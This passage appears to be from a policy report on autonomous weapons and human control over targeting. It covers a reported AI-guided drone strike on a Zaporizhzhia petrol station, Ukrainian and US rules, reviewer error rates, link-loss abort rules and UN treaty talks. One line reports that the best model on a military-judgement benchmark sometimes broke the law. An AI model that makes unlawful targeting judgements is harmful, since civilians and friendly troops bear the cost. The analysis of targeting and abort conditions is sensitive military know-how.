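His account is still quite plausible, because the parts existed, the task was simple, and the result he described was modest. If ten drones hit two soldiers and a truck, most of the drones probably found nothing, missed, or hit something that nobody reported.

The trial provides almost no evidence about recognition errors, because the drones did not have to distinguish Russians from Ukrainians. Whoever drew the boundary of the search area had already decided that everyone inside it was an enemy. This can work if no friendly troops or civilians are in the area and none enter before the last drone has exploded. It is risky during a counter-offensive, because friendly troops are trying to move into such areas and these drones had no link for calling them off.

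### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded at or near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* carried the first official account that day, from the head of the regional administration. He said the drone had struck the station's grounds, killed two people and injured nine, including an eight-year-old boy. He didn't mention AI. The death toll later rose to three, and The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

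The claim about AI came seven weeks later. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the findings of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that people had programmed the drone to fly to this particular petrol station, and that once it was close, software selected the object to hit, "most likely propane tanks". The drone crashed into a wall before reaching its target. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

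Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian outlet in exile, describes the evidence and a gap in it. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two drones of this type, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. The evidence that drones of this type were used is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one of them killed the three people.

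| Claim | Evidence | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Russian drones of this type carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for AI | Wreckage of two other drones | Nvidia recognised it from reporters' photographs |
| The drone that killed three people also carried one | Ukrainian investigators' findings | None reported |
| Nobody was steering it | No antennas, and no radio signals from its group of about six drones | None reported |
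| Its software could recognise and attack propane tanks | Ukrainian officials' description of unencrypted code | None reported |
| It was heading for the propane tanks on 6 July | Inference from the code and the flight | None reported |

The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio, but they don't show that software selected the target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Bondar calls the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, but a drone could use such a computer only to navigate. Investigators found terrain images in the module that the drone could compare with the view below to stay on course. The code is stronger evidence than the chip, because a drone that only navigates doesn't need a list of objects to attack. Only the Ukrainian side has described that code. Publishing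 it, or letting a foreign laboratory examine the module, would settle much of the question.

These accounts describe a failure of steering or navigation, not of recognition. The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building. It may have recognised the propane tanks correctly before it hit the wall, or may not have detected them yet. Nobody suggests that it mistook Bubynets for a soldier or the station for a depot.

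The people who sent the drone were responsible for the most important decision, to attack a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia has aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and none of the accounts suggests that this one supplied the army. With a perfect recognition model, the drone would have reached the tanks and possibly caused a worse explosion.

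A pilot with a video link might have seen people and turned away, or might have flown round the wall and hit the tanks. Kramer mentions the argument that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons, because a weapon that identifies its target before striking is safer than an unguided shell. That may be true when an army is trying to avoid civilians, but the software doesn't protect people standing beside the object it has been set to find.

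Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon is also debatable. Its operators had selected a particular petrol station, so the software only had to pick an object within it, much as a guided missile might home in on one part of a ship. The drone might therefore count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. It would clearly have been autonomous if it had searched for any petrol station in the city. The Bakhmut drones fit the definition of an autonomous weapon much better, because they received only an area and a list of things to attack.

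### Tests on both sides

According to Meduza, Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the July attack. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes two other Russian models with the same Nvidia computer: the V2U, whose abilities are uncertain, and the MS001, which Ukrainian air defences intercepted in the Sumy region. Both descriptions come from Ukrainian intelligence or officers. They are probably reliable about the parts, which anyone holding the wreckage can inspect, and less reliable about what the software did in flight.

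In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had lost his post as defence minister in mid-July, said that Ukraine had also tested a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot. He said Ukraine had used it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but hadn't mass-produced it. His account carries more weight than a maker's claim because he ran the ministry until shortly before he spoke. But he also named the drone among the technologies he would like to work on if he moved to a private company. Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths from these strikes.

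### What Ukraine's rule forbids

Sources disagree about whether Ukraine has a rule limiting autonomous attacks. In 2025, Bondar told Nover that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force. According to Glavcom, Kokhanovskyy said at the June 2026 press event that the Ministry of Defence banned full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and that this was why the Bakhmut method had not come into wide use. In August, UNITED24 Media reported that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets, but the same article says that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" on deploying autonomous weapons.

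These statements are compatible if the ban is an internal ministry rule or a condition for buying weapons, rather than a published law. The ministry may also have introduced it after Bondar's interview. None of the accounts quotes the ban's text or gives its date. The evidence shows at most that, as of August 2026, the ministry required a person to confirm the target before a drone attacked, and may have allowed exceptions for tests such as those in Crimea. Reports on the Russian drones cite no comparable Russian rule.

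Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary from January, says that troops increasingly use drones that attack without human intervention at the final stage. "Final stage" probably refers to the last part of the flight, when software steers towards a target that a person has chosen. The phrase causes some of the confusion because it also sounds like what the ministry bans. The ban must concern the decision to attack, because otherwise it would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukraine has been buying in large numbers.

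Descriptions vary even on the human's role in the decision to attack. Bondar said that a human has to be able to step in and stop an attack (a human on the loop), and a moment later that a human gives the final confirmation (a human in the loop). A crew that confirms an attack but loses its video link ten seconds before the strike could meet the second requirement without being able to stop the attack.

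The most detailed Ukrainian text, *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2025), is only a recommendation. It is a booklet from Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation, and two of its four authors are from the legal department of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. It acknowledges a "lack of clear regulations" for the Ukrainian armed forces and says that both the selection of a target and the moment of attack must remain under meaningful human control. If feasible, at least two independent sources should confirm that the target is lawful. The crew should identify the target again in real time before the strike and suspend the attack if any doubt arises. If enemy soldiers surrender to a drone, the crew should, where feasible, use the drone to give them instructions.

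The booklet also recommends that an autonomous weapon switch to a safe mode if it loses contact, by returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself. It advises using such weapons only where people can monitor the situation and intervene. The drones that Kokhanovskyy and Fedorov described could meet neither recommendation, since they had no link to their operators. An ordinary drone with terminal guidance falls outside the booklet's definition of an autonomous system because a person selects its target, so it may continue after the link fails. Under the checklist, a crew may not launch until it has confirmed every point, including that the operator keeps the final decision, but there is one large exception, which applies if "a superior commander’s authorisation is obtained".

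Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. He added that it changes nothing if a pilot disagrees with the AI and turns out to be right. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the pressure is real, but his second point is wrong if the pilot can refuse the attack, since a pilot who recognises a friendly tank and turns the drone away saves the three people inside.

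Kokhanovskyy said officials are already discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban. If the ban rests only on ministry policy, the ministry could probably relax it without a vote in parliament.

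## Where human control should sit

Under Ukraine's ban, a person must confirm a target before the attack. People can also control a weapon earlier, by limiting where it may search or refusing to approve it for use, and later, by stopping an attack that has begun. These controls catch different errors and require different amounts of time, radio links and staff.

### Five places for a human decision

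Months or years before launch, officials can test a weapon and decide whether soldiers may use it, and in what conditions. A commander can then limit the area, the time and the types of target before the weapon is launched. A pilot can choose the target from the drone's video, or software can propose targets while a person approves or refuses each one. If the weapon attacks by itself, a supervisor can watch it and stop it.

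| Place for the decision | Wrong class | Wrong allegiance | Wrong status | Change after approval | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | Partly, by avoiding places full of similar vehicles | Yes, if no friendly forces can enter the area | Partly, by avoiding civilians; can't catch a surrender | Only by keeping the flight short | Planning time and current unit positions; no link in flight; few staff |
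| Personal choice of the target | Yes, if the picture is clear | Only with visible markings or unit positions | As far as the person can see or find out | No | Seconds to minutes per target; a video link; about one crew per drone |
| Approval of each proposed target | Yes, except for targets the software missed | Only with visible markings or unit positions | As far as the person can see or find out | No | Seconds to minutes per target; a link that carries pictures; one reviewer for several drones |
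| Supervision with power to stop | If the supervisor notices in time | If the supervisor notices in time | If the supervisor notices in time | Yes | A link that lasts until impact; constant attention; one supervisor for several drones |
| Testing and authorisation | Yes, by rejecting models that are often wrong | Shows how often the weapon fails, but can't correct a single case | Rarely | Can confirm that the weapon breaks off when it should | Months; no link; expert testers and realistic sites |

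Limits before launch work without a radio link and still use what the commander knows about the current battle. If his nearest tanks are 10 kilometres from the search area, he can use that fact even though no camera could tell them from the enemy's. It also gives him a time limit:

longest safe flight = distance to the nearest friendly unit ÷ its top speed − age of the position report

At 30 kilometres an hour, those tanks need 20 minutes to arrive. If the report of their position is 5 minutes old at launch, the drone has to finish within 15 minutes. A drone that patrols for four hours could meet them anywhere in the area.

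Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Tight limits reduce that uncertainty, but they don't distinguish between targets inside the permitted area, so the weapon could still strike an enemy tank whose crew has just surrendered.

An operator who approves a target may see less of the scene than one who chooses it, though the two tasks can look much the same on screen. A pilot who searches the video himself may notice an ambulance behind a tank, while a reviewer who receives a cropped picture with a box around the tank may not. Armies like using reviewers because each one can serve several drones.

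A pilot or reviewer who keeps watching after the decision becomes a supervisor, and only a supervisor can respond to a change after approval. But one supervisor can't watch many attacks at once. If he needs five seconds to take in a scene and decide, he can check at most two drones during an 11-second dive, so if ten drones dive together, at least eight attack unchecked.

### Two reviewers of the same 200 tanks

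Suppose that software proposes 200 tanks as targets on a front where both armies have the same number of tanks. It includes 47 friendly tanks because mud, cages and bad angles hid their markings. In this example, a reviewer with a map of friendly units that doesn't depend on the drone's camera catches 60 per cent of these 47, while a reviewer who sees only the image the software examined catches 10 per cent.

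Both also refuse some enemy tanks. Say that the first refuses 5 per cent of them, because an old report shows a friendly unit where an enemy one has since arrived, and that the second refuses 10 per cent because he is mostly guessing. (All these rates are invented.)

| | No reviewer | Reviewer with the same image | Reviewer with unit positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tanks refused, of 47 | 0 | 5 | 28 |
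| Friendly tanks attacked | 47 | 42 | 19 |
| Enemy tanks wrongly refused, of 153 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Enemy tanks attacked | 153 | 138 | 145 |
| Friendly share of attacks | 23.5% | 23.5% | 11.5% |

The reviewer with the same image refuses one friendly tank in ten and one enemy tank in ten. He would have done equally well by refusing every tenth tank without looking at the image, though the army could still truthfully say that a person had approved every strike.

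A reviewer's value depends on how much more often he refuses wrong targets than right ones. For the reviewer with unit positions, that ratio is 60 to 5, or 12. For the reviewer without them it is 1, so his decisions contain no information about whose tank it is. More training or a stronger sense of responsibility wouldn't raise the ratio much, because mud covers the paint in his picture too. Over Iraq in 1994, the useful information was on the control aircraft's screens, but the people who approved the attack were in the fighters.

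Even the better reviewer approves 19 friendly tanks, with 57 soldiers in them, as targets, which no commander should accept. If the commander restricts the software to an area where nine in ten tanks are enemy, only about 7 of 200 proposals are friendly, and the same reviewer would reduce that to about 3. The limit on the area prevents more mistakes than the reviewer does, and nobody has to apply it tank by tank. The drawback is that enemy tanks in the mixed area are left to crews who can establish whose they are.

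Checking unit positions also takes time, and the tanks keep moving during the check. At two minutes per tank, one person needs six hours and 40 minutes for 200 tanks, and checking them all within an hour would take seven people.

### When the link fails

A person approves a strike based on the scene at one moment, but people and vehicles can move before the drone arrives. The next table shows how far they can move in that time, using the earlier example of a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and locks on from 300 metres, one kilometre or two kilometres.

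| Time until the strike | A person walking | A tank at 30 km/h | A bus at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 15 m | 90 m | 150 m |
| 36 seconds | 50 m | 300 m | 500 m |
| 72 seconds | 100 m | 600 m | 1,000 m |

From one kilometre away, a camera with a 30-degree view shows a strip about 540 metres wide. In the 36 seconds between the pilot's approval and the drone's impact, a bus that was outside the picture could drive up beside the tank. The crew could also climb out with their hands up, friendly infantry could reach the tank, or smoke could make the tracking software switch to another vehicle.

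If jamming cuts the link during this time, the drone can abort, return or continue.

A drone that aborts has to disarm itself, explode in the air or crash somewhere harmless. This protects people near the target best, but if an army's drones always abort, the enemy can stop every attack with a jammer. The army would also lose most of what terminal guidance has gained in Ukraine. Returning preserves the drone if it has enough battery and can navigate without satellites, but it also brings a live explosive back towards friendly soldiers, some of whom shoot at any drone they see.

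Letting a weapon continue its attack after it loses contact with its operator is easiest to defend when little can change at the target. Just Security describes Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal. There were no Ukrainian units on those airfields to hit by mistake, and a surrender was unlikely because the targets were parked aircraft.

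By contrast, a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya. According to Just Security, Turkish Kargu-2 drones there identified supply convoys and retreating fighters and attacked them without a data link to an operator. The maker disputes that the drones acted autonomously. If they did, no operator would have seen a retreating fighter stop and raise his hands to surrender.

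The two cases also differ in who chose the target. A drone that continues towards a tank its pilot picked is carrying out a human decision that may be a few seconds old, whereas one that searches for a tank after losing its link selects a target that no person has seen.

Designers can reduce the risk of a drone continuing an attack after approval by setting conditions for aborting it. For example, the drone could abort if more than 15 seconds have passed since approval, if the tracker has lost the vehicle even briefly, or if a person or bus appears nearby. Software can misjudge these conditions too, but a false alarm usually wastes one drone, while a false identification during target selection can kill a friendly crew. It is therefore reasonable to trust software to cancel an attack well before trusting it to choose one. Defence against an incoming missile is an exception, because wrongly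 cancelling a shot can kill the people it was meant to protect.

### What US policy requires

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that in 2016 American diplomats called this wording deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where a weapon operates.

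The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Of the five places, testing and limits set before launch can together satisfy the directive if both are good enough.

The testing requirements are quite demanding. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise break off or seek operator input. A drone without a link to its operator therefore has to break off. Autonomous weapons that fall under the special review need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before soldiers receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

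Just Security suggests that, on a natural reading, the United States doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That may be true in practice, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. But the directive sets conditions for such weapons and doesn't ban them. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

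The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. An opinion article published the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the update as unfinished, and the 2023 version appears to be the latest whose text is public.

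The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the "ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". A strict reading of this definition would rule out a drone that nobody can watch or recall after launch, while a looser one would allow it if the army could inspect the results afterwards and correct the next batch. The new directive would have to specify which reading applies.

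US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later that weaker safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the update would prevent attacks on American troops, including those that begin with a recommendation from decision-support software. He also said that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. This seems a realistic worry, since an enemy who finds one appearance that a model misidentifies can use it repeatedly.

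Good rules also need people to carry them out. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so these answers don't show that unsafe weapons reached soldiers. The office that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February it had filled three of the posts, too few to give much help to more than 300 projects.

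In a September memo, the department set out how it wants to speed up the authorisation of defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. That is fair, because drones can kill soldiers who are waiting for a defence to be authorised.

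Under the memo, the services also must not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. For weapons that recognise targets, it would matter greatly whether a new location counts as such a change. Shaya's radar tests suggest it should, because the same software did far worse in new scenes.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A supplier may also want a say in how an army uses its software. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had a dispute over issues including the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons.

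The June memorandum favors the government in such disputes. It requires that no company be able to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that soldiers depend on, and it orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit government use of their products. The memorandum's wording is slightly narrower, since it refers to a repeated pattern of conduct and allows exceptions of up to a year. By October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

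The government has a good argument against a remote off switch. A company can't see the battlefield, and soldiers could die if it disabled their software during a fight. And elected governments, not software companies, should decide how a country defends itself.

A condition of sale is different because both sides know about it before anyone depends on the product. It works much like an authorisation to use a system for planning but not for choosing targets. A developer often knows better than its customers where its model fails. Written tests of military judgement support some caution, since even the best model in WARBENCH, one of Anthropic's own, sometimes broke the law.

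A model of Claude's size wouldn't fit on a small drone, so such drones matter less to the dispute than it might seem. The model would most likely be used in command software that proposes targets or plans. Just Security points out that it is unclear where such software falls under the directive's definitions. A company could therefore keep its model out of "fully autonomous weapons" while the same model proposed 200 tanks as targets to a reviewer who could check them only against the drone's picture.

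### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to adopt a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, Cordula Droege of the ICRC says the effort is "not about banning all autonomous weapon systems".

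The evidence supports treating people as a special case, since a person can surrender in a second and the tests of military judgement didn't check whether software would notice a surrender from the air. But the ban on targeting people would do little about friendly fire. It wouldn't cover an autonomous anti-tank drone, which targets objects and could still attack its own side's T-72s. The prohibition on unpredictable weapons might not cover the drone either, because its failures would be predictable if it consistently nominated friendly tanks as targets in a quarter of cases.

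States have discussed rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that the expert group in Geneva has replaced the popular phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the American wording, the new phrase doesn't specify how much control is required, so either could cover both reviewers of the 200 tanks. A rule requiring reviewers to have information beyond the weapon's own image would distinguish between the two.

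The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report contains elements for an international instrument but does not decide whether it would be binding. Before the treaty's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch and two other organisations called in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

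The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. States gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what its legal force should be. Decisions required consensus, so a few states could block a binding mandate. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible.

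The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before. It had also spoken of "missed opportunities" after the previous review conference, when it said it was confident that states would find a path to binding rules the following year (ICRC, 2021).

### The case for more autonomy

Advocates of more autonomy usually begin with jamming, because a weapon that needs human approval is useless if the enemy can cut the link. This is a strong argument for terminal guidance but a weaker one for letting the drone choose its target. Armies can also keep the link by using fibre-optic cables, though a cable limits where a drone can fly.

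Some kinds of defence leave people very little time to decide. If a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water, a missile flying at 5 metres comes over the horizon about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it arrives in roughly 90 seconds. One person could perhaps approve a shot at a single missile in that time, but ten missiles would leave nine seconds for each, and less after subtracting the interceptors' flight time. Someone deciding whether to fire on a tank beside a wood seldom has to act that quickly.

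The shortage of operators may be the hardest problem to solve. If each drone needs three to six people, as Ukrainian and Russian strike missions typically do, flying 100 drones at once takes 300 to 600 people. The United States plans to use far more drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new military command for autonomous warfare should begin operating by October 2027 to build cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers.

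Hepworth and colleagues argue that the aim should be "command" rather than "control" when robots outnumber people, because control assumes that someone manages each machine closely. Many Western armies already practise mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, then trusts subordinates to work out the details. A commander could direct a group of robots in a similar way.

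The comparison with mission command supports setting good limits before launch. But mission command also relies on subordinates who understand the problem and use their initiative when the plan no longer fits, and a drone lacks both abilities. A lieutenant who finds friendly vehicles where he expected the enemy will stop and call someone, but a recognition model that detects a T-72 where one was expected would not stop, even if the tank were friendly. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate machines "Yes and No" on a number of the principles, depending on context. They also say trust depends on competence at the assigned task, and nobody has published a test showing that machines can tell friendly tanks from hostile ones well enough to justify that trust.

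The staffing problem also affects how good a review can be. Suppose 50 drones each propose a target every five minutes, for a total of ten proposals a minute. Two reviewers can keep up if they glance at each picture for ten seconds, but the army needs 20 if they spend two minutes checking unit positions for each proposal. The army will be tempted to choose the quicker review because it needs fewer people.

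Software can reduce the number of targets a person must review by comparing each proposed target with the map of friendly units and passing on only the doubtful ones. If a reviewer's information matters as much as the reviewer's presence, this filtering has to be acceptable. People would still be needed to account for what isn't on the map, such as a patrol that is due back but has lost its radio.

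In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further, proposing machine-readable legal terms that software checks before each action an AI system takes, and a register that ties every system to a responsible person or organisation. For a weapon, this would make it clearer who has to answer for an attack, but it wouldn't ensure that the attack hit the right target, because software can't apply a rule against attacking friendly tanks unless it can tell which ones are friendly.

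### Whether approval is an illusion

Critics object that human approval is meaningless if nobody understands why the system gave its answer. An operator who approves "tank, 0.84" without knowing what produced that answer seems to be taking responsibility for a decision the software made. The experiments on automation bias strengthen the objection.

This is right about a reviewer who has only the software's image, but mostly wrong about one who has unit positions. The second reviewer has separate evidence about whose tank it is, so he can refuse the target without knowing why the software proposed it.

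The objection is hardest to answer when software lists people as suspected fighters. An analyst who can't see how the software combined a man's records can judge little besides the records themselves, so he needs access to them and enough time to read them. If he has neither, his approval mainly determines who gets the blame.

Understanding why the software identifies a target as it does can help the people who test it more than the operators who review its output. An operator with ten seconds to decide could never have worked out that a neural network classifying radar images relied on the ground around the vehicle, but an official who read the researchers' results could have refused to authorise the software.

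An army can also test whether its reviewers' approval is meaningless. In exercises, it can include wrong targets without warning and compare how often reviewers refuse the wrong targets and the right ones. If the two rates are about equal, as for the second reviewer of the 200 tanks, the critics are correct about that arrangement, and the army should change what the reviewer sees or stop claiming that he is in control.

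### At sea and in the air

Missile defence is the best case for letting a weapon fire automatically under human supervision. The attacker determines how quickly the defenders must respond, and the weapon protects people who can't move out of the way. The Patriot accidents exposed the risk to friendly aircraft, so commanders should decide in advance when to switch on automatic fire, keep their own aircraft on routes away from the battery, and switch automatic fire off when the salvo ends.

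Interceptors that target Shahed drones are also good candidates for autonomy, because the type of drone is almost enough to identify which side it belongs to, and a mistake usually destroys equipment rather than killing people. The army still has to keep crewed aircraft out of the area and consider where the wreckage will fall.

The case is much weaker for attacks on ships. Even at 30 knots, a ship moves less than a kilometre a minute, so a person normally has time to choose the target and find out whose it is. Jamming may justify letting a missile continue towards the ship that person chose after the link fails, but it doesn't justify sending the missile to look for any ship of a certain shape, because a merchant vessel or a neutral warship may be nearby.

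### On a front with mixed forces

Where both armies drive the same tanks, a person should choose each target, or approve it using information from outside the drone. Most of the benefit that Ukrainian crews report comes from software that steers the drone after this decision, so the army gives up fairly little by leaving the decision to a person. A short lock-on distance also helps.

Autonomous search for vehicles is easier to justify well behind enemy lines, away from civilians and where no friendly unit could arrive during the flight. If a friendly brigade breaks through unexpectedly and the drones have no communications link, a commander can stop the next launch but can't recall the drones already in flight, which is another reason to keep each flight short.

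Friendly infantry are harder to protect than tanks because many carry no tracker, and the tape on their sleeves is a poor basis for an automatic decision to fire. A gun that fires at people should therefore keep a person at the controls, as DevDroid's guns do.

### In a town

In a town, the main question is usually whether the law allows the attack. A van may carry ammunition in the morning and a family in the afternoon, so its shape and its owner's allegiance may not show whether attacking it is lawful. Limiting where a weapon can operate doesn't help much when civilians live throughout the area. The published tests don't support letting a drone search a populated street and choose people or vehicles to attack by itself.

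The arguments for autonomy don't overcome this. Speed matters if a drone is attacking an ambulance, but shooting down that drone is air defence, not a search for people on the ground. If an army has too few operators to check its targets in a town, it can attack fewer targets.

For buildings, people need to do most of the checking before launch, when they have time to find a recent picture and ask what the place is used for now. A pilot's last look can still catch a playground that is missing from the target file. For vehicles, the pilot should keep the link to the weapon as long as possible and lock on late.

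In a town, buildings often block radio signals, so crews should expect to lose the link on the final approach. If that happens, the drone should abort by default and crash on an empty roof or yard that the crew picked before the dive. The enemy may then save a vehicle by jamming the link, and the army will have to find the vehicle again outside the town.
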